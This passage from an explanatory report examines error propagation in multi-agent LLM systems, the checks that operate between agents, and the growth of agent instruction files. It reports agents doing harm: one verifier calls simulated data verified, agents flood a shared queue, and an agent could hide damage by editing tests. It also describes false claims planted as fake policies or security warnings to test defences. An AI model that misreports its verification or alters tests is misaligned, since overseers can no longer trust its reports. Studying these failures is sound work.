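### Errors that change form

The model leaves out how a false claim changes as it spreads. Agents calculate with it, summarise it and draw conclusions from it, and each change can make it harder to recognise.

Suppose the shop's payment code records 500 refunds of $19.99 as 20 cents each. One agent reads the refunds from the database. A second adds them up and gets about $100 instead of about $10,000. A third writes that refunds cost the shop almost nothing, and a fourth approves a plan to offer refunds for twice as long. A reviewer could compare the first agent's figure with a customer's receipt, but can't do this with the final plan because it contains no figures.

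Singh and Pawar measured this effect in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using a chain of four agents that wrote financial analyses. They took questions from FinanceBench, a question set about company finances, and planted 346 false statements at the first stage. They describe four states of an error: a raw fact, a figure derived from it, a passage of narrative, and a conclusion in which the error is no longer visible.

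GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last. An error's chance of escaping detection was 24.6% at the first boundary between stages, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Of the planted errors, 23.7% survived to the end undetected.

Multiplying the three escape probabilities gives only about 11%, less than half the share that survived. One possible reason is that some errors are hard to detect at every stage, so an error that gets past one boundary is more likely to get past the next. The product rule fails for the same reason when mistakes cluster in hard jobs.

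A stronger model helps but probably does not remove the problem. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the best model in the study, found 87.0% of errors at the first stage. Singh and Pawar did not measure its rate at the fourth stage, but they project from their model of the chain that it would find only about 60% to 65% of errors there.

### Chains that weaken errors

Passing text through several agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all previous answers, then wrote a new answer.

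The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored them for false or unsupported content on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. In the chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
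| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error remained | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent distorted or wrongly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement came from agents deleting claims rather than correcting them. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly in the chains of three, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent scored 0.792.

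The main comparison also can't separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of its model. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, which means GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The score could have fallen because later agents corrected earlier ones, or because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3.

A separate test of all six possible orders suggests that both explanations are partly right. The choice of model mattered, because the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when LLaMA went last and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did. But GPT-5.3 also made fewer unsupported claims when it went last, with two earlier answers to work from, than when it went first and averaged about 0.418.

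The agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' study had very different jobs from those in Singh and Pawar's. An agent that rewrites an answer about DNA can recognise many errors by using the original question and its own general knowledge. An agent that turns a revenue figure into a narrative can't check the figure against general knowledge, and the narrative may hide a mistake from the next agent. Most project instructions are like the revenue figure, since no model has learned from its training that this particular shop stores money in cents.

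### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4. These factors don't measure how many times more wrong answers the agents give than a single agent.

The study compared five designs in 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. It used nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. In the independent design, agents worked on the task without seeing each other's output, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator checked the subagents' results before combining them.

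The paper defines the "trace-level" factors 17.2 and 4.4 as measures of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, and estimates them from the tokens in the agents' transcripts. The factor is 1 for a single agent, 7.8 for agents that debated with each other, and 5.1 for a hybrid of debate and central control.

The paper reports a separate "task-level" factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. This is the share of tasks that a multi-agent system fails divided by the share that a single agent fails. Calculated from the average success rates, the ratio is 1.18 for independent agents, which failed 63.0% of tasks against 53.4% for a single agent, and 1.01 for the centralised design.

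Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while designs in which agents checked each other or an orchestrator checked them made 22.7% fewer on average. The researchers counted these errors with a checker for each kind of task. If a single agent had a factual error rate of 20%, the rate would be 20.9% for independent agents and about 15.5% for the designs with checks.

| Compared with a single agent | Independent agents | Central orchestrator |
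|---|---|---|
| Trace-level factor | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Failed tasks | 1.18 times as many | 1.01 times as many |
| Factual errors | 4.6% more | 22.7% fewer (average of all designs with checks) |

The orchestrator does better than independent agents on all three measures, but the trace-level factor is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Independent agents exchanged no messages and had no coordination failures in the paper's count of error types. They also took only 58% more turns than a single agent, far short of 17 times as many. In the statistical analysis, the factor on its own did not significantly predict how well a system performed. The success rates and factual errors are therefore better guides to the harm that errors cause.

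The benefit of an orchestrator is consistent with the experiment on star networks. A hub can stop a worker's error before other workers see it, but the hub's own errors can reach every worker directly.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Running several agents on the same task protects against mistakes only if the agents fail for different reasons. In that case, it is unlikely that all of them will fail at once.

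A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens based on its context, then chooses one with some randomness. Copies of one model with the same prompt start from the same probabilities. When one choice is much more likely than the others, most copies will make it even if it is wrong, though randomness makes their wording differ.

Anthropic repeatedly saw agents make the same choices in its experiments with groups of agents. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, where agents had to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which produces images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.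 Agents in this group with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

Agents that behave alike can also overload a shared system, which is more serious than choosing the same branch name. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent might have gained an advantage this way, but together the agents blocked the queue.

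Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than agents in the laboratory, because they will have different contexts and come from different developers. Subagents under one orchestrator are closer to the laboratory case, because they often share a model and an instruction file, and the same author writes their briefs.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often copies of a model fail together. Three copies each tried to infer something hidden about a teammate from its behaviour, such as which convention it followed in a card game.

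| Model | One copy is wrong | All three are wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies shared nearly all of them. When one copy of Opus was wrong, all three were wrong about four times in five, compared with one in two for GPT-5.4-mini, so the second and third copies of Opus added very little protection.

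Shared errors sometimes do less harm than independent ones. Beaumaster and Schrater consider two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. If a job fails when either is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors but only 20% of the time with fully shared errors. This applies to two subagents that write different parts of the refund code, because both parts must work. If a job fails only when both judgments are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with fully shared errors. This applies to an author and a reviewer, because the reviewer is useful only when it catches what the author missed.

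Adding more copies soon adds little information. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for how much information m agents provide when their errors are correlated. If each agent's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of r, the information is m / (1 + r(m − 1)). With r = 0.5, three agents provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and 20 agents provide as much as 1.9, with the total staying below 2 however many are added.

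Using different models can lower the correlation, but probably won't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers make some of the same mistakes. Models shared more mistakes when they had the same developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that letting agents talk to each other often made them more likely to succeed or fail together. The effect varied by task and was strongest on questions about general knowledge and common misconceptions.

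Mixing models can also lower performance if some are weaker. In a small test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

Agents running on different models would still read the same text from the harness, so one outdated line in AGENTS.md could mislead all of them in the same way.

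## Checks between agents and what they miss

A check at a handoff compares one agent's work with a reference, such as a brief, a source document or the result of running the code. Developers can use a reviewing agent, a clarifying question before work starts, a record of where each claim came from, or an executable test. These take different amounts of work, but the choice of reference matters more, because a check can't find an error that is also in its reference.

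### Reviewing agents

A reviewing agent usually receives the finished work, the brief and the project's instruction file, and checks whether the work follows the other two. Each review requires at least one more model run, plus a rewrite and a second review if the reviewer finds a problem.

Giving one agent the role of reviewer is not enough to stop errors from spreading. The outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted still spread in CrewAI, where the reviewer saw only what the manager sent it, in LangChain, where it saw the output of earlier agents, and in AutoGen, where it saw the whole conversation.

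Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error, even when it is in the transcript. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on research questions. In 68 runs (72%), something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its context and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

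The study found incorrect verification in 44 runs. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabricated fact in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective brief in 2. Reviewers need more specific instructions than "check the work", because they have to look for a fact's source to catch a fabrication and need the user's original request to catch a corrupted handoff.

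According to the study, an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of the failed runs, more than any other kind of check. But a Claude model made all these judgments, and nobody reran the jobs with such a reviewer, so the 74% measures how often useful evidence was available rather than how often a reviewer would have used it.

A reviewer may also need the original sources. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that a weaker subagent's summary often omits signs of an unreliable source that a strong model would notice if it read the source itself.

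An orchestrator that checks a subagent's report against its own memory can make the result worse. In web-search experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and judged the report to be wrong.

Reviews can introduce lasting errors too. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that searched for proofs of open mathematical problems and kept its reviewers' criticisms in memory. Wrong criticisms then misled later attempts, and because the problems were open, there was no known answer to check them against.

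### Clarifying questions

Asking a question before work starts can prevent an error that a reviewer would otherwise have to find. AgentAsk, a module by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), checks every message between agents for four types of handoff error, which the researchers identified in 824 execution logs. Along with the message, it receives the user's query or the current subgoal, the identities of the sender and receiver, and their recent exchanges.

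| Type | Example | Share of errors in the logs | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a value, unit or structure is wrong | An agent reads "a quarter of the remaining pages" as a quarter of the whole book | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Data gap: a necessary detail is missing | A message about a text function doesn't cover empty text | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift: a name or symbol changes its meaning | An agent confuses one person's first-round score with another's | 27.3% | 58.3% |
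| Capability gap: the agent lacks the skill for the step | An agent playing an economist answers "2 years" when asked how much a tree grew | 6.8% | 49.5% |

The last column comes from later benchmark tests. A question counts as settling the error if AgentAsk doesn't flag the same handoff as needing another question. This doesn't prove that the answer was correct.

For each message, AgentAsk decides whether to ask, which agent to ask and what to say. It first learned to imitate the decisions of a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then taught it when a question was worth its cost:

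- **Effect:** It gained 1 point for a question that needed no follow-up, lost 1 for a question that did, and got 0 for not asking.
- **Frequency:** It lost λ × max(c − 1, 0) points, where c is the number of recent questions and λ sets the size of the penalty. A single question was therefore free.
- **Result:** It gained a small bonus for using the correct format and a larger reward if the whole job succeeded.

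In GPTSwarm, one of the four frameworks tested, imitation alone raised scores by less than 1 percentage point on each of five benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the gains were 2.3 to 4.3 points.

AgentAsk raised the average score by 3.3 to 3.5 points across the four frameworks. The paper's headline gain of 4.69 points came from a version in which GPT-5 asked the questions. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge and short programming exercises, so the gains may differ for current models and longer jobs.

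Lin and colleagues report costs for three frameworks. AgentAsk runs on a small model with 4 billion parameters and added 3% to 10% to the cost of a job and 3% to 19% to the running time. The added time exceeded the advertised limit of 10% in 5 of 15 combinations of framework and benchmark. With GPT-5 as the questioner, the cost rose by 18% to 44% and the running time by 21% to 40%.

Asking more questions would not necessarily help. When the researchers removed the penalty for frequent questions, accuracy on one programming benchmark fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, and the added running time rose from 3% to 18%.

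AgentAsk might have helped with *The Night We Met*, the novel that an orchestrator mistook for a song. It could have compared the brief with the user's query and asked whether the title referred to a book. But it asks other agents, usually the sender, and can't consult a document or a person. If the sender is mistaken, its answer will probably repeat the mistake.

### Records of where claims came from

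The claim-tracking layer by Xie and colleagues sits between agents and checks each message before delivery:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into atomic claims, each small enough to verify separately.
2. A small language model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. A claim is green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them and yellow if it does neither.
3. In the fast mode, yellow claims pass with a warning. In the balanced mode, the layer verifies those from influential agents, such as the orchestrator. In the strict mode, it verifies all of them, using a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini's judgment.
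4. If any claim is red, the layer blocks the whole message and returns it to its author with the contradicting evidence. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the red claims and delivers the rest.

The layer also stores each claim's source, time and relation to other claims, so a developer can trace a false claim back to the agent that introduced it.

The researchers tested the layer by planting one false claim per run in three frameworks. They stated the claim plainly, presented it as a cooperative instruction such as a company policy, or disguised it as a security warning. The table gives averages over all three forms.

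| Defence | Result free of the false claim | Result free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail, a guard that replaces unsafe messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
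| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail often stopped the false claim by making the job fail. Claim tracking worked better partly because it can reject a single claim and keep the rest of the agent's work.

The paper also reports that only 2.2% of runs avoided the false claim without any defence, but this figure comes from a separate test and isn't directly comparable with the table. Agents usually ignored plainly stated false claims even without a defence. Averaged over the same frameworks and forms as the table, roughly a third of undefended runs avoided the false claim, so self-review achieved almost nothing. The undefended runs in the separate test used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. If those figures are typical, a job takes about three times the resources in the fast mode and about eight times in the strict mode.

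Blocking was essential, since only 3.1% of runs avoided the error when the layer detected false claims but didn't block them. Protection also varied by framework. In LangGraph, the fast mode stopped only 58% of claims presented as cooperative instructions.

The researchers built the experiment's knowledge base themselves. A company would have to supply one and keep it correct, or the layer could confirm a false claim. If the layer confirmed that the shop stores money as floating-point numbers, its rules would mark a later, correct report of integer cents as red and block it.

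### Executable tests

An executable test runs a program and compares its behaviour with an expected result. Someone has to write the test, but running it usually takes few resources and doesn't require a model to judge the output. An O'Reilly essay argues that when behaviour is stable enough to specify precisely, a test often takes fewer resources than another round of review.

The essay also recommends automatic checks of the data that agents hand over. At the shop, a check could require every refund to have a whole number in a field called "amount_cents". It would reject 19.99 before the payment code ran. But it would accept 1999 as the refund for a $9.99 purchase, because 1999 is a whole number. *VReAct* (2026) observes that a check with fixed rules is repeatable but passes any error that its rules don't cover.

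*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) shows that tests can miss code that follows outdated instructions. Xu and Wu asked agents to add features to 40 small projects whose instruction files contradicted the code. In 20 of 80 runs without a safeguard, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. All 80 of Claude Code's runs passed the tests, although 86% of its choices followed the outdated file.

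The tests were much better at catching damage to existing code than at catching new code that followed an old convention. Many of these conventions, such as printing messages instead of logging them, don't change the results that ordinary tests check. Xu and Wu also restored the original test files before running them. Without that step, an agent that changed both the code and its tests could have hidden the damage.

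Tests can also be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) found defects in the official checking programs of six benchmarks. In one group of 70 suspected defects, running counterexamples confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Nearly all the others were inconclusive because the benchmark's own reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' setup.

### When the instruction is wrong

A check that compares work with its instructions passes work that follows a wrong instruction. Suppose 30 of 100 errors come from wrong instructions and 70 from agents departing from correct ones. A reviewer that catches 95% of departures finds about 67 errors. A perfect reviewer with the same instructions finds 70, and adding reviewers can't raise that limit.

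*Rosetta* (Sankaralingam, 2026) documents such a case. Rosetta's agents read a research paper about a computer chip, write a mathematical specification and turn it into a program that predicts the chip's speed. One reviewer compares the program with the specification. In the specification for a chip called CraterLake, the older design used for comparison wrongly included a component that only CraterLake has. The program matched the specification exactly, so it passed.

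A dedicated reviewer compared the specification with the research paper, but the flaw remained after three rounds of criticism. Rosetta produces three versions of each analysis and selects the best. Sankaralingam writes that the selection avoided the flawed version, but also attributes the human evaluators' score of 3 out of 5 for the CraterLake program to the same flaw. The flaw may therefore have reached the final result.

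Another Rosetta reviewer caught a different error by applying a rule from outside the specification. A program for a chip called Anton matched its specification but calculated the chip's performance from the results it was supposed to test. The reviewer rejected it because the general rule required predictions to come from the hardware's physical limits.

At the online shop, the stale line in AGENTS.md turned a $19.99 refund into about 20 cents. Whether a check can catch this depends on its evidence:

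| Check | Evidence from outside the instructions | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with the brief and AGENTS.md | None | Approves the refund code |
| Reviewer that also reads the payment code and database | Current code and data format | Can find the conflict |
| Question to the orchestrator | None, if it knows only AGENTS.md | The orchestrator repeats the stale rule |
| Question to a developer | The developer's knowledge of the change | The developer can correct the rule |
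| Claim record that accepts AGENTS.md as proof | None | Confirms the false claim |
| Claim record that requires proof from the code | Current code | Can block the claim |
| New tests written from the brief | None | Expect the wrong format and pass |
| Trial refund through the payment system | The amount that the customer paid | Fails, because 20 cents is not $19.99 |

O'Reilly's essay recommends reviewing a specification before anyone implements it. It suggests asking a second agent to find ways a program could meet the written criteria and still violate their intent. At the shop, that agent would need to look beyond AGENTS.md, because the file is consistent and omits the switch to cents.

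When the instructions and the code conflict, either could be wrong. For example, the team might have written a new rule before updating the code. The trial refund is stronger evidence because its expected result, $19.99 back for a customer who paid $19.99, comes from neither the instructions nor the code.

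## Why instruction files keep growing

After the trial refund at the online shop fails, a developer can prevent the next mistake by finding and deleting the line about floating-point numbers in AGENTS.md, or by adding the line "Always record refunds in integer cents." Adding a line takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the rest of the file. Deleting one is riskier because the developer may not know why it is there. A colleague could have written it for a payment partner that still expects floating-point amounts.

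It is also easier to notice the harm from deleting a rule that the project still needs than the harm from keeping a useless one. An agent may soon make a visible mistake without the needed rule, whereas a useless rule adds a small burden to every session that is hard to trace back to the rule.

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) surveyed 99 developers, and 78% named correcting an AI error as a reason for changing their rules. They added text to 69% of the rules they corrected. Additions also made up 50% to 80% of the rule changes in edit histories. New features were more prominent than corrections in those histories, so AI errors are only one reason the files grow.

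### Deleting a rule without knowing its reason

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that instruction files grow because maintainers forget why they added each rule. Chakrabarti calls this "catastrophic remembering", after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

A maintainer who knows the reason for a rule can check whether it still applies. Without the reason, the maintainer has to experiment, and testing one deletion at a time can mislead. Suppose AGENTS.md contains both "Store money as integer cents" and "Never use floating-point numbers for prices". Deleting either line changes nothing because the other still prevents the mistake, so both lines look unnecessary, but deleting both brings the mistake back.

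A maintainer would have to test every subset of the file's instructions to find every dependency of this kind. A file with n instructions has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten instructions and about 550 billion for 39, the median number per file in Chakrabarti's data.

A complete audit takes this much testing, but a maintainer can get by with less. They can delete instructions one after another, test after each deletion, and restore any instruction whose removal causes a failure. This takes n tests, and in the example it would remove one money rule and keep the other. It may not find the shortest possible file. Each test also has to cover many jobs, because agents vary from run to run and some rules matter only in rare tasks.

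Small tests of this kind can be cheap. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) replayed five past agent failures in copies of a private repository, each with and without the fix that had followed it. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure did not return even without the fix.

Only one of those three cases tested the removal of a written rule, which told agents to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. Three runs without the rule are too few to establish that it is unnecessary. But such runs do provide evidence of whether a newer model would repeat the original failure, which even a maintainer who remembers that failure may not know.

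### A model of forgotten reasons

Chakrabarti measures an instruction's age in commits, the saved changes to its file. The deletion hazard h(a) is the probability that a maintainer deletes an instruction at age a, given that it has survived until then. The model treats it as a product:

h(a) = ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the probability that the maintainer can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the probability that the instruction proves unnecessary. Under the model's assumption that the same fraction of remembered reasons is lost with each commit, ρ(a) = e^(−ba), and the half-life of a reason is ln 2 / b commits.

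The probability that an instruction survives to age a is the product of its chances of surviving each commit:

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

Fitted to the histories of real files, the model gives b = 0.222, a half-life of 3.1 commits, and a constant s of 0.072. These values imply the following:

| Age in commits | Reason still recoverable | Chance of deletion at this commit | Instructions still in the file |
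|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5 | 33% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 75% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 74.5% |

The hazard, or chance of deletion at each commit, shrinks so quickly that its sum stays finite even over an unlimited number of commits. Most deletions happen early, and 74.5% of instructions are never deleted. If a file gains A instructions per commit, it therefore holds roughly A × 0.745 × t instructions after t commits and grows without limit.

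If maintainers add ten instructions per commit, they add 1,000 over 100 commits and never delete about 745 of them. Over 200 commits, they would add 2,000 and never delete about 1,490. If each instruction instead had a constant 3% chance of being deleted at each commit, it would last 33 commits on average, and the file would level off at about 330 instructions.

The 74.5% figure accounts only for instructions deleted individually, not for wholesale rewrites, which remove far more. It also assumes that the chance of deletion at each commit keeps falling towards zero. If each instruction faced an additional constant 1% chance of deletion at each commit, only about 27% would survive 100 commits. None of the paper's five curves combines an early fall with a small constant rate.

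The half-life is also an indirect measure of forgetting. The deletion rate halves over 3.1 commits, and the model attributes that fall to forgetting. The histories only show what was deleted, and nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered.

### How the files grew

Chakrabarti split every version of each instruction file into individual instructions and matched them from one version to the next, allowing for small changes in wording. This produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes from 1,867 GitHub repositories.

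At its peak, a file had on average 226% more instructions than it started with, so a file that started with ten would have about 33. Individual instructions became only slightly longer. At the end of its history, the median file held 39 instructions, and one file in ten held at least 131.

Growth varied widely between files. Among files with more than one version, the median grew by only about 19%, so a minority of fast-growing files accounts for much of the 226% average. About 64% of repositories with several versions gained instructions, and 27% lost them.

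Many files have also been revised too few times to test the model's long-run predictions. In the larger dataset by Cardoen and colleagues, files averaged 2.8 revisions, fewer than the assumed half-life of a remembered reason.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, found a similar habit of adding more than deleting when they examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories:

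| Tool | Files changed in more than one commit | Median time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67.4% | 24 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 59.7% | 71 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 59.2% | 22 hours |

The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for all three tools. Developers tended to edit the files in short bursts, and a third or more of the files never changed after the first commit. Chakrabarti drew the repositories from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' list, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were independent.

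### Rewrites and regrowth

In Chakrabarti's data, 67.2% of instruction disappearances happened in commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Maintainers deleted another 40,355 instructions in other commits. Maintainers can replace a whole file without judging each line, so this pattern fits the idea that they no longer know what the lines are for.

The files then grew again. For 52 files with a long enough history on both sides of their first rewrite, the medians correspond to this pattern:

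| Point in time | Instructions in a file that reached 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten commits before the rewrite | 79 |
| Just before the rewrite | 100 |
| Just after the rewrite | 27 |
| Ten commits later | 39 |

After the rewrite, the file grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before, so the paper describes regrowth as faster than the original growth. The percentage is higher because the file was smaller. It gained fewer instructions than before, about 12 over ten commits compared with 21.

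Some of the regrowth replaced rules that the rewrite had removed. When developers added an instruction that restated an earlier one, 60% of the time they were restoring something a rewrite had cut. This suggests that some rewrites removed rules the projects still needed. (A later section examines the advice to delete instruction files and rebuild them.)

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded the same cycle in one private repository over six weeks. Its rules grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. A manual cleanup cut them to 11,877 words, but three weeks later they had reached 15,122.

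A size limit did not stop this growth. In the third week, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added an automatic check that capped the length of AGENTS.md, which had reached 3,543 words. The file shrank to 1,435 words by the end of the study, but rules moved into skills and instruction files in subfolders. A team that measures only its main file could wrongly conclude that its instructions have shrunk overall.

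### Other explanations for the growth

A falling deletion hazard does not prove that people forget reasons, so Chakrabarti compares this explanation with four others:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the histories contain |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements go out of date | Older instructions face a higher chance of deletion | The chance falls with age |
| The project moves on to other concerns | Older instructions face a higher chance of deletion | The chance falls with age |
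| Weak instructions disappear early and sturdy ones remain | The chance falls along a different curve | The geometric curve fits better |
| Maintainers spend a fixed effort on pruning, however long the file | The number of deletions stays flat as the file grows | Deletions rise, but more slowly than file size |

The first two explanations predict the wrong direction. Requirements may still go out of date, but maintainers evidently don't delete old instructions often enough for this to raise the hazard.

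The third explanation is harder to dismiss. If half of all new instructions were poor and maintainers soon deleted them, the survivors would have a low chance of deletion even if everyone remembered the reason for every instruction. Under the paper's main method, forgetting fits much better than the paper's version of this explanation, scoring 0.815 compared with −0.482. (A perfect fit is 1, and a negative value is worse than using the average.) Under a second method of estimation, the geometric curve for forgetting still fits better, but by much less, at 0.658 compared with 0.543. On the fitted values, both curves let files grow without limit.

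Limited effort probably also explains part of the growth. When a file doubles in size, deletions rise by only about 67%, so each instruction gets less attention. Even after controlling for file size, instructions become less likely to be deleted as they age.

The most direct sign of memory is that authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people deleted them. Within a single commit and section of a file, authors deleted their own instructions 1.16 times as often as neighbouring ones written by others. Authors may know better why a line is there, but they may also feel freer to remove their own work.

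### Comments that record the reason

If forgotten reasons cause the growth, recording them should slow it. Few developers record them; only 0.9% of the instructions in the histories contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". After allowing for size and age, files that ever contained such a phrase were 33% less likely to be rewritten wholesale, though their maintainers may have been more careful.

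Chakrabarti therefore ran a controlled experiment based on IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas. Each task hid two or three requirements, and a prompt had to be built up over repeated rounds:

1. One model, the executor, wrote a response using the current prompt.
2. A program checked two randomly chosen requirements. After a failure it gave only a vague complaint, for example that the number of sentences was wrong.
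3. Another model, the maintainer, added or deleted instructions. It started each round without any memory of earlier ones.

Some maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction. Each comment recorded the failure that led to the instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, the evidence that would refute that guess, and the guesses that earlier maintainers had ruled out. The next maintainer read these comments, but the harness removed them before the prompt reached the executor.

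Claude Haiku 4.5 played both roles in 184 tasks of 51 rounds each. Excess size is how much longer the final prompt is than the benchmark's own instructions, which averaged 2.2 per task.

| Comments the maintainer read | Final instructions | Excess size | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic, unrelated to the task | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Reasons for the current instructions | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

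Comments that gave reasons eliminated nearly all of the excess length without lowering the share of requirements satisfied. But that share was low. For comparison, the benchmark's own instructions satisfied 85.6% of requirements, and an empty prompt satisfied 22.2%. A prompt could therefore reach the right length while containing the wrong instructions. In a shorter version of the experiment, commented prompts that ended at exactly the reference length satisfied only 34% of requirements, while those that ended shorter, but not empty, satisfied 51%.

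The shorter version of the experiment also makes it less certain that the reasons given in the comments kept the prompts short. It lasted 15 rounds and compared each prompt with a slightly smaller reference, from which Chakrabarti had removed instructions that made no difference. Without comments, maintainers' prompts ended up 56.0% longer than the reference. With their own comments, the prompts ended up 12.7% longer, but with irrelevant comments from a different task, they ended up 0.2% shorter.

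The share of requirements satisfied was 5.1 percentage points lower with irrelevant comments than with relevant ones. This is better evidence than a shorter prompt that the content of the reasons mattered, because a maintainer can shorten any prompt by deleting useful instructions or leaving them out. Maintainers who wrote comments that nobody later read finished 35.9% above the reference, but still got nearly half the benefit of the full method. Having to state a reason may itself discourage needless additions.

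Free-form comments did not help. In another test, maintainers who wrote them finished with 83.6% excess size, about the same as the 84.1% without comments, while the structured form produced prompts 6.0% shorter than the reference. Chakrabarti chose this form after trying five others on the same kind of task, so its advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

Whether comments removed nearly all the excess size also depended on the model. When Claude Opus 5 maintained the prompts, those without comments were 572% longer than the reference after 15 rounds. Comments reduced this excess by 351 percentage points, but the prompts were still more than three times the reference length. Prompts with comments also met 8.3 percentage points more of the requirements than those without.

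Two shorter tests, one on real user requests and one on programming conventions, used a model instead of a program as the judge. Comments reduced excess size from 38.5% to 14.5% on the user requests. On the programming conventions, prompts went from 1.7% above the reference to 32.7% below it, while satisfaction stayed about the same. Each test covered 32 tasks and only six rounds, so neither shows what happens to a file over months.

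### A small test on real repositories

Chakrabarti also tried the method on instruction files from 11 repositories whose maintainers had later rewritten them. Claude Opus 5.5 read each project's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for every instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned each original file, once with these reasons and once without. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 37 past tasks with each version, and two other models judged whether its work followed the instructions in the maintainers' rewritten file. Five of the 11 rewrites carried a coding agent's signature.

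| File | Instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

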